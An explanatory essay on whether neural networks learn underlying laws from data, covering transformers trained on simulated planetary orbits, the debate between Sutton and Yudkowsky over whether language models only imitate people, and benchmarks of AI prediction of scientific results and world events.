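A trace model succeeds if it predicts what the computer will do, and a weather model succeeds if it predicts the weather. Scientists have sometimes drawn more than predictions from their records. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions to show that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity:

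F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be. Newton's law does too, and it also applies to tides, falling objects and spacecraft. Two research teams have tested whether a neural network trained only on planetary positions learns something like Kepler's description, something like Newton's, or neither.

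### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws. Each had up to ten planets and a star with half to five times the Sun's mass. The program recorded the positions of the star and planets either every week or every six months. These positions are recorded observations with no human opinion in them, and their only measurement error comes from rounding.

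The network was a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of tokens. Each bin was about 0.014 astronomical units (AU) wide, where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. They trained the network on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position from the earlier ones in the same solar system.

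Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new solar systems. The table shows how many times larger the mean squared error was for two simple prediction methods.

| Simple method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet stays at its last recorded position | 6,100 | 8,800 | 1,100 |
| Planet is at the average position of its orbit | 4.0 million | 3.5 million | 3,700 |

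### The inductive bias probe

Accurate predictions do not show how a network arrives at them. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network a new task with very few examples and examined what it did. Many rules fit a few examples, so the rule a learner chooses shows its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to learn. A physicist who saw a few measurements of a planet would look for a rule based on the planet's state, meaning the position, velocity and mass that determine how it will move next.

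One of their simpler tests shows how the method works. A counter starts at the first of five positions on a line and can move left, move right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at the second position, so they lead to the same state. The probe then has four steps:

1. Assign each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the network further on a small set of sequences with these labels.
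3. Have the copy predict the labels of other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and check whether sequences that end at the same position keep getting the same prediction.

Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and let m_D(x) be the prediction for x after training on the small dataset D. The probe calculates two scores:

respects state = share of pairs with m_D(x) = m_D(x′), among pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

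distinguishes state = 1 − share of pairs with m_D(x) = m_D(x′), among pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Both scores are necessary, because a network that gave every sequence the same label would get a perfect first score and a second score of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 means no useful information and 1 is perfect.

After training on the five-position line, a transformer's preferred next move was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. On the board game Othello, 99.9% of preferred moves were legal, and the scores were 0.70 and 0.62. The networks did better on lines with fewer positions, and MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that their performance fell quickly as the examples became more complex.

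The Othello results suggest a reason. The transformer was worse at telling two different boards apart when they allowed the same legal moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). It seems to have learned as much about the board as it needed to predict a legal move, and training did little to reward learning more.

Vafa and colleagues built 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, in which the value to predict was a simple function of the planet's state. They compared the network with a reference model that received the state directly. If the network had been using Newton's quantities, it would have treated two situations as similar whenever the reference model did. Instead, it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

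### The force laws it implied

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on gravity directly. They trained it further to predict the force on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger test, they trained the network to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 simulated solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. They ran the search on five random samples of the predictions, calling each sample a galaxy.

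| Sample | Formula that best fit the predicted force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁ × m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Here m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's. Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The network probably does not calculate any of these formulas, since the search always returns its best short fit, even when that fit is bad. The search method was not the problem, because it found Newton's law in all five samples when Vafa and colleagues applied it to a simple model that received the true state.

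A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network could not have worked out that mass, or the force, from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. Two values are enough to determine the contribution of the masses, so the network only had to predict the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. That network's formula, m₁ / e^r, was also wrong.

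Large language models did no better, although their training text contains Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the coordinates of a planet at 450 times, with the true force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. The prompt described a planet orbiting the Sun but did not mention that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and the formulas that best fit them depended on the mass of the planet or the star but not on distance. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger language models have appeared since.

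### Why the spatial map failed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the network's design. One problem was that the network had to learn from examples which of the 7,000 bins were close together. A network represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which starts out random, so two neighboring bins are at first as unrelated as two arbitrary words.

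Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had learned the bins' coordinates only roughly. They fitted a weighted sum of each embedding's numbers to the bin's true coordinate, and the best fit explained 86% of the variation (an R² of 0.86). When they drew a circular orbit using the network's own coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly has difficulty calculating distances, which it needs to calculate gravity.

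They studied the problem further using a point that moves back and forth along a line. With D training tokens and V bins, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Keeping the shortfall the same with twice as many bins therefore takes slightly more than twice as much data. But with 7,000 bins, the improvement slowed a lot as the data grew toward 100 million tokens. Reducing the number of bins to 128 helped greatly.

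The alternative was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network takes its own predictions as input, small errors accumulate, and with continuous coordinates nothing corrects them. In their tests, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space.

They corrected this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, while keeping the correct next position as the target. Like GraphCast, the network then learned to predict well from imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every training set size they tested. Without noise, bins could still be more accurate when there was a lot of data, which agrees with what Vafa and colleagues had found.

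### From ellipses to forces

The improved network still did not work the way Newton's theory does. When it could use 100 earlier positions, it represented the shape of the orbit instead. Liu and colleagues then limited it to the last two positions, because Newton's laws need no more than that. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

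The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path toward the star. In Liu and colleagues' units, the acceleration at distance r from the star is 1/r² and the time step is 0.2. The path therefore bends by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 per step at a distance of 1, and by 0.01 at a distance of 2. A network given only two positions has to work out this bend from the planet's distance, which requires calculating something equivalent to the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue around it.

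To check this, Liu and colleagues looked for each quantity inside the networks, again using weighted sums.

| | Last 100 positions | Last 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse (R²) | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Gravitational force (R²) | about 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Error in long forecasts | lower | higher |

The contrast is a matter of degree, and networks with intermediate limits fell in between. In the last row, the network that represented ellipses made better long forecasts, because averaging over 100 positions removes more noise than averaging over two. So a developer who kept whichever network predicted best would have discarded the one that represented forces.

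Both kinds of network learned from the same orbits. The data contained no human judgment, so human skill cannot explain why one network represented the force more precisely than the other. The positions contained enough information for either description, and the network's design determined which one it learned. Genewein and colleagues suggested that a system would need to form new concepts from raw data to go beyond human concepts. These experiments indicate that raw data alone does not ensure that a network forms the concept a physicist would want.

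The distinction matters most outside the training data. Newton's law can predict how a planet will move if a second star passes nearby, whereas an ellipse only describes its orbit around one star. Similarly, a physics model's equations still apply to cyclones stronger than any in the archive. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network needs the underlying mechanism to predict radically new situations, but they did not test their networks on any.

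Their data were also easier than Vafa and colleagues'. They used a single time interval, and all their planets orbited stars of the same mass. If the star's mass varies, the network can calculate a planet's speed from two positions, but it needs at least a third to calculate how strongly the star pulls the planet. Limiting the network to two positions therefore worked partly because the researchers had fixed the star's mass, which Newton's law has to account for.

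### Whether the force was there all along

Another reply to Vafa and colleagues is that their test may have destroyed the information it was meant to find, because training a network further changes it. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a network of the same size and compared two ways of obtaining the force. The first was to retrain the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues had done. The second was to leave the network unchanged and take a weighted sum of its internal values.

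On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the retrained network's predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force. The weighted sum from the unchanged network reached 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a weighted sum of the raw positions. Internò and colleagues found that retraining had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance. They attribute this to the narrow retraining data, in which every star had the Sun's mass.

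This is good evidence that Vafa and colleagues' network contained more physics than its force predictions suggested, but weaker evidence that it had found Newton's law. The weighted sum was still off by 24.5% on average, and the formula derived from it contained 1/r² plus a leftover term that depended on the distance and the star's mass. Internò and colleagues also chose the layer of the network that did best on the same 50 test sets, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. The narrow data also cannot explain every failure, because Vafa and colleagues' larger test included stars of many masses.

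The two methods also test different things. A weighted sum can show that information about the force is present, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on that information when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues had already argued that several incompatible descriptions might be readable from the same network, and that reading them out would not show which one the network uses. Retraining can also mislead, because the network can learn the answer during the test. This evidently happened when Internò and colleagues tested a network on a simulation of an exploding star. Retraining reduced the error in estimating energy from 140% to 18%, even though the original network had predicted the explosion badly.

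### Adding physics to the training

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and the long context but changed other parts of the training. In one version, the network also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, a measure of its rotation around the star that stays constant throughout an orbit. This reduced the average squared error in position from 0.86 to 0.14 AU² across five training runs. The network did not use its angular momentum predictions to forecast orbits, so training on them must have improved the forecasts by changing what the network learned.

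The predicted forces improved less. Christou and colleagues measured how well the predicted direction of the force matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none on average. The ordinary network scored 0.34. The best version scored 0.54 in a single training run, after they gave it positions relative to the star and trained it to represent each planet's changes over time consistently. This version was not the best at forecasting ordinary orbits.

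*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) finds a similar gap in other recent models that learn to predict their surroundings. It reports that their training objectives do not recover the process that generated the data.

### Laws that nobody knows yet

Researchers have recovered laws from astronomical records, but they built prior knowledge into their methods. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on thirty years of positions of the Sun, planets and major moons, then used a formula search to find Newton's law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues point out that the network's design already included Newton's laws of motion. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) describes earlier work in which a formula-search program recovered the orbit of Mars from historical tables, after researchers had added knowledge of astronomy by hand. An equation for an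 orbit is also closer to Kepler's work than to Newton's, because it describes the planet's path and not the force that produces it. Real records are harder to work with than simulated ones because they contain measurement errors and the effects of several bodies at once, such as the Sun's pull on the Moon as it orbits the Earth.

In each of these orbit studies, the researchers knew the right answer before they began. A researcher has to specify the state in advance to use the inductive bias probe, and must already have the concept of force to search for it inside a network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only what a researcher already knows to look for. They suggest adding a second program that would search the network for simple relationships and write them as equations.

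*From Kepler to Newton* says in its summary for general readers that the key was a few simple assumptions rather than more data or larger models. The assumption that recent events matter most is general and does not involve gravity. But the researchers chose exactly two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations. In a field whose laws are unknown, a researcher would have to try different limits without knowing which one was right. In this case, choosing the limit by forecast accuracy would have led to the wrong one.

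## Language models: text that mixes human judgment with records of the world

The orbit networks trained only on planetary positions. The language models behind chatbots train on text that is mostly human behavioral data, such as recipes, court rulings and arguments about football. The text also includes recorded observations, such as planetary positions, star tables, rainfall totals, error logs and the results sections of scientific papers. A newspaper, for example, prints a columnist's opinion of the economy next to the previous day's share prices.

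A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a text. That token can be a human judgment, such as "disappointing" in a film review, or a recorded observation, such as "14.2" in a thermometer log. Both kinds can appear in a single sentence, so a claim about what a model can learn from human judgments may not cover everything it learns from text.

### What people would say and what will happen

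Sutton does not think that text teaches a language model about the world. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that people have a model of the world, and that language models mimic people without having one themselves. He said that they can predict what a person would say, but "they don't have the ability to predict what will happen."

Patel objected that a language model does make predictions and learn from surprises, because training compares each predicted token with the actual one. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, so it is an action rather than the world's response to an action.

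This reply makes one point about feedback and another about data, and the one about feedback is largely right. A chatbot's settings normally stay fixed once training ends, so a user's unexpected answer does not change them. Patel noted that a model can still spot a mistake and switch methods within one conversation. But surprises do change the settings during training, as Patel said.

Sutton describes the training data as situations paired with what a person did, which is accurate for only some of the text. The description fits a film review but fits a thermometer log badly, because a person who reads 14.2 on the thermometer cannot write another number without falsifying the log.

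### Predicting a text and writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued the opposite in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), pointing out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The page's author chose 101 and 103 and multiplied them. The model is given 10,403 first and has to find the factors. For primes with several hundred digits, the multiplication is still easy, but no existing computer can factor the product.

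A model also has to predict recorded outcomes in results sections and news reports. When a scientist writes down what an experiment showed, for example, the model has to predict the result from the sentences that come before it.

Yudkowsky similarly argues that a person can make an error without understanding it, but a model that predicts the error has to know that person's habits. An actor who can reproduce another person's errors is not necessarily as error-prone as that person. The argument concerns what a model may know rather than what it tells its users, since a chatbot that perfectly imitates an error-prone person still passes on the errors.

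In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, another page that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to astronomy. They imagine a model trained only on texts from before 1602 that must predict each entry in Tycho Brahe's journal. Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but about every two years it seems to move backward for a couple of months. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the network helped predict these reversals, even though Brahe never discovered the law behind them.

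This is a good answer to Sutton because, in Brahe's journal, what a person would write closely matches what happened in the sky. His skill as an observer affects the size of the measurement error, but his understanding of planetary motion does not limit the model.

The page on parroting that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It* gives a medical example. A report describes a patient's sudden confusion and tremors and then turns to the level of ammonia in the blood. The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, and the next word is "normal". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct word:

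loss = −log₂ 0.2 ≈ 2.3 bits

If the next word had been "elevated", the loss would have been only 0.5 bits. Training adjusts the network to make "normal" a little more likely after such a description. The model had to predict a laboratory result that the doctor only had to copy.

But the doctor probably knew the result before starting the report, which may have changed how they described the symptoms. A model can therefore reduce its loss by learning how doctors write before reporting an abnormal result, which teaches it about doctors rather than ammonia. This is less of a problem in Brahe's journal, because he recorded one night's position before he could observe the next.

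These examples show what training rewards, which may be more than a network can learn. A hash function turns a text into a string of characters, which is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a web page lists hashes followed by the original texts. Training rewards any progress toward reversing the hashes, but we should not expect a network to succeed. For this reason, commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the difficulty of a task does not show how well a trained model will do it.

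The argument establishes that the reward for better prediction continues past human level. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that surpassing people by predicting better is possible in principle. They write that modern language models look "not quite there yet" and cite the orbit studies.

### Asking a question or continuing a record

A model that has learned how a planet moves might still give the wrong answer when asked about its motion. Cunningham shows why with two prompts about Venus, a question and an unfinished sentence from an observer's log.

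Venus returns to almost the same place in the sky on the same date every eight years. Suppose the training text comes from astronomers who had not noticed this, and whose tables put Venus 3 degrees too far east. If asked where Venus will be on a given date, a good predictor would give the position from the tables, as the astronomers would, but it would complete a sentence reporting an observation on that date with the position recorded eight years earlier.

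In the notation used for the forecasters, a model answers the question by predicting from p(h|x), the distribution of human answers, and completes the unfinished sentence by predicting from p(y|x), the distribution of outcomes. A single model can learn both, but someone who only asked it questions would conclude that it was no better than the astronomers.

Cunningham knew of no clear-cut real example, but the idea suggests that researchers may underestimate a model if they ask for its opinion instead of testing how well it continues a record.

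### How much of the text consists of records

Rewarding a skill does little if the training text rarely gives the model a chance to practice it. Suppose one token in a million comes from a table of planetary positions, and knowing the law of motion would save 5 bits on each of those tokens. The average loss would fall by only 0.000005 bits per token, out of a typical total of a few bits, so a developer who watched only the average would not notice.

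A network can still learn from rare targets, because each one affects its settings during training. The number of examples probably matters more than their share. Ten trillion tokens of text, roughly what recent models train on, would contain 10 million tokens of planetary positions. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network trained on 20 billion, 2,000 times as many, and still did not reliably apply the law of gravity to new tasks.

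In a more encouraging example from Cunningham, GPT-3 could write Catalan and answer questions in it fairly well, even though Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text, about 35 million words. But Catalan is closely related to Spanish and French, so much of the other text also helped. Physics textbooks could similarly help a modern model predict planetary positions, though the model would then have learned the law from people, and its success would not show that it could find a law people had missed.

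Computer code provides a more direct test. In Meta's experiment, adding execution traces to the training data greatly improved a model's predictions of program outputs. The model had already been trained on trillions of tokens of text and code, which had evidently not taught it this skill well.

Authors and editors also choose which records to publish. If journals print more successful experiments than failed ones, a model will learn to expect success too often. Human choices create this coverage limit even when every published result is accurate.

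### Guessing the next word

Language models were already better than people at predicting text in 2022. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people read random passages from the web and guess each token before seeing it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses over about five hours and scored between 26% and 32%.

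Part of the gap came from people's unfamiliarity with tokens. It shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. In a second game, 54 people estimated how likely one token was compared with another and again did worse than small models, though some found the scoring hard to understand.

Small models that beat people at predicting the next word still wrote less coherently than people. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to estimate the probability of all of them. After the words "My favorite city is", a writer can name any city. To predict the next word well, a model has to know how often people on the web name each one, which is little help in writing a good essay. Predicting web text also rewards memorizing rare names and facts, perhaps more of them than any person can remember. *The pitfalls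 of next-token prediction* (2024) makes a related point about general knowledge, and adds that a model could predict text better than people and still be poor at planning.

A language model's average prediction score on web text cannot answer Sutton's objection, because most of the tokens are people's choices of words and the score does not show how well the model predicts the few that record something about the world. Predicting people's choices better also does not guarantee better performance. For example, the Go network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did but lost to it.

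### Picking out the real result

Tests that use new scientific results are more informative. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, in which each question has two versions of the abstract of a recent neuroscience paper. One is the original, and the other describes the same study with a different result. For example, one version might report that a drug increased activity in part of the brain, and the other that the drug reduced this activity.

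The test had 200 questions, and guessing would score 50%. The 171 neuroscientists chose the original 63.4% of the time. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the question raised this to 66.2%. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the experts' average.

Luo and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the two texts and counted the more probable one as its choice, instead of asking the model which version was right. This is closer to Cunningham's unfinished sentence than to his question. Base models did better than versions of the same models trained further for conversation. Luo and colleagues suspect that conversational training interferes with scientific inference. Another possible reason is that this training teaches a model to reply as a helpful person would, instead of continuing a scientific record.

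The papers might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers looked for signs of memorization. They compared how predictable each passage was to a model with how well an ordinary compression program shrank it. A passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict is probably one it has memorized. Lincoln's Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. This check would probably miss a paper that appeared only once in the training data, because articles known to be in some models' training data looked much like articles known to be absent. In a separate check, the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early papers were more likely to have appeared online before training ended.

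The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods as well. But authors write an abstract after they know the result, and their description of the background may hint at it, as with the doctor's report. The experts read the same hints, so the comparison is fair, but 81.4% probably overstates how well the models could have predicted the results before anyone ran the experiments.

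The models and the experts had trouble with different questions. The correlation in question difficulty averaged only 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backward also did very well on BrainBench. A model can evidently learn the patterns that link methods to results without processing text the way people do.

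### Predicting AI experiments

Choosing between two research ideas is closer to a decision that scientists face. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which method would win on most of the benchmarks, then tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after its training data ended. The system could search only for papers from before that date.

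| Training of GPT-4.1 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None on research outcomes | 51.4% |
| Which idea won | 77.0% |
| Its own written reasoning, when it led to the right answer | 48.0% |

The improvement came from training on recorded outcomes, and training the model to write out its reasoning did not help. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was often unsound even when the answer was right. What the model had learned from text also mattered, since the same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

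Some of the improvement may come from more consistent answers rather than better scientific judgment. The researchers asked about each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so flipping a coin each time would score 25% rather than 50%. The untrained model may have had some ability that its inconsistency hid.

Wen and colleagues also compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority choice was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The system was right on 29 (64.4%), an advantage of seven pairs. On ideas from an unpublished project, which no model could have read about, the system scored 63.6%.

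*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports the finding about training. It reports that relatively small models trained on recorded benchmark results predicted outcomes at least as well as leading models.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested newer models without training them on past outcomes. AI models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as estimating taxi fares, and carried them out. Five models received the current program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Because the researchers ran the experiments themselves, the answers could not have been in the training text. But the tasks came from old public competitions, so the training text may have described what worked in them.

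| Model | Share of variation explained (R²) | Correct direction | Predicted change per unit of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the last column that all five models underestimate large changes. But any sensible forecaster would do this when much of the outcome is unpredictable, because the best guess then lies closer to the average than many outcomes do. Dividing R² by the figure in the last column gives the actual change per unit of predicted change, which is about 0.8 for Opus 5.5. When it predicted a large improvement, the real one therefore tended to be somewhat smaller, so its forecasts were slightly too bold.

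These results show that the best models can predict a good deal about experiments that had not yet happened. Nobody asked people to make the same predictions, so we can't tell from these results whether the models are superhuman.

### Physics, chemistry and biology

Models do less well when they predict the results of natural-science experiments without being shown two complete versions. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about experiments published after March 2025, a date chosen to be later than the models' training data. They turned off web search so the models could not look up the papers. Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, scored between 14% and 26%. Experts who answered questions in their own subfields scored about 20%.

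The experts were much better than the models at recognizing which results they could predict. Their accuracy was about 80% on questions they rated very feasible to answer without an experiment and about 5% on those they rated impossible, while the models' accuracy was around 20% whatever rating they gave. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when they assigned one version a much higher probability than the other. Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence, while Luo and colleagues calculated it from the models' probabilities. The tests and models differ in too many other ways to show whether this difference in method explains the contrast, but a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to which results it can predict.

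*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models predict scientific advances. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from a list 79.2% of the time, when guessing would score 25%. But it was right only 49.1% of the time about whether a described advance would happen by a given date, which is worse than the 57% it would have scored by always answering no.

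This seems to support Sutton, but the low score may partly reflect the difficulty of telling real findings from altered ones, since some questions described a real finding with a detail changed. GPT-5.4 did only about one percentage point better on advances published before its training data ended, whereas a test of forecasting should become much easier when the answer may already be in the training text.

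### Predicting people and events

Sutton's distinction between what a person would say and what will happen does not apply in some fields. In a survey experiment, for example, researchers show people different messages and compare their answers, so what people say is the outcome to predict. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* covers 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers, and the differences between its simulated groups predicted the real effects about as accurately as pooled human forecasts did. It also did well on studies that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended, though it overestimated the size of the effects.

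ForecastBench tests predictions about a wider range of events, such as conflicts and economic statistics. Forecasters answer before the events happen, so the outcomes cannot be in a model's training data. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events.

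The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical methods to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems in another tournament.

Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of 527 forecasters had convincingly beaten that price by August 2026. Since the price summarizes the opinions of human traders, an AI system could score well on these questions by copying it. The other questions come from sources such as economic data and have no market price to copy. In May, AI systems had matched superforecasters on those questions.

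These results are hard to reconcile with Sutton's statement that language models cannot predict what will happen. They are weaker evidence about what a model learns from its training text, because the leading systems also search for current information and combine several models' forecasts.

### What current models cannot settle

By late 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Like the Navier–Stokes proof, these solutions are weak evidence about training on text alone, because the models also had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the result of each check is a recorded observation. A finished proof does not show how much each kind of training contributed.

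Sutton would not accept the proofs as evidence about the physical world. When Patel mentioned AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is more like planning. A mathematician can calculate the consequences of assumptions, whereas a learner has to discover what happens in the world. A model could therefore become superhuman at proofs without learning anything new from the star tables in its training text.

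The results on AI experiments are also hard to attribute. Opus 5.5 explained 35% of the variation at its lowest reasoning setting and 49% at its highest. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to improve this kind of reasoning, so part of the model's success may come from that training rather than from text.

An experiment like the one with withheld hurricanes could separate these influences. Researchers could train two base models on the same text, except with measurements and results sections removed for one, and test both on new experiments. They could then give both models the same reinforcement learning to see whether any difference remained. This would be very expensive at the scale of a leading model, but smaller models might be enough, since those with 7 billion parameters did about as well on BrainBench as larger ones.

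The clearest evidence so far comes from base models with no reinforcement learning, which identified real results on BrainBench more often than neuroscientists did. So predicting text can be enough to surpass experts at a scientific task. But this does not show that the models found a pattern scientists had missed. Papers contain their authors' interpretations as well as their measurements, and a model could have done well by combining what thousands of authors already knew. The models also only had to pick the correct result from two choices. To match the Brahe example, a base model would have to predict new observations better than any scientist could, using a regularity not described in its training text.
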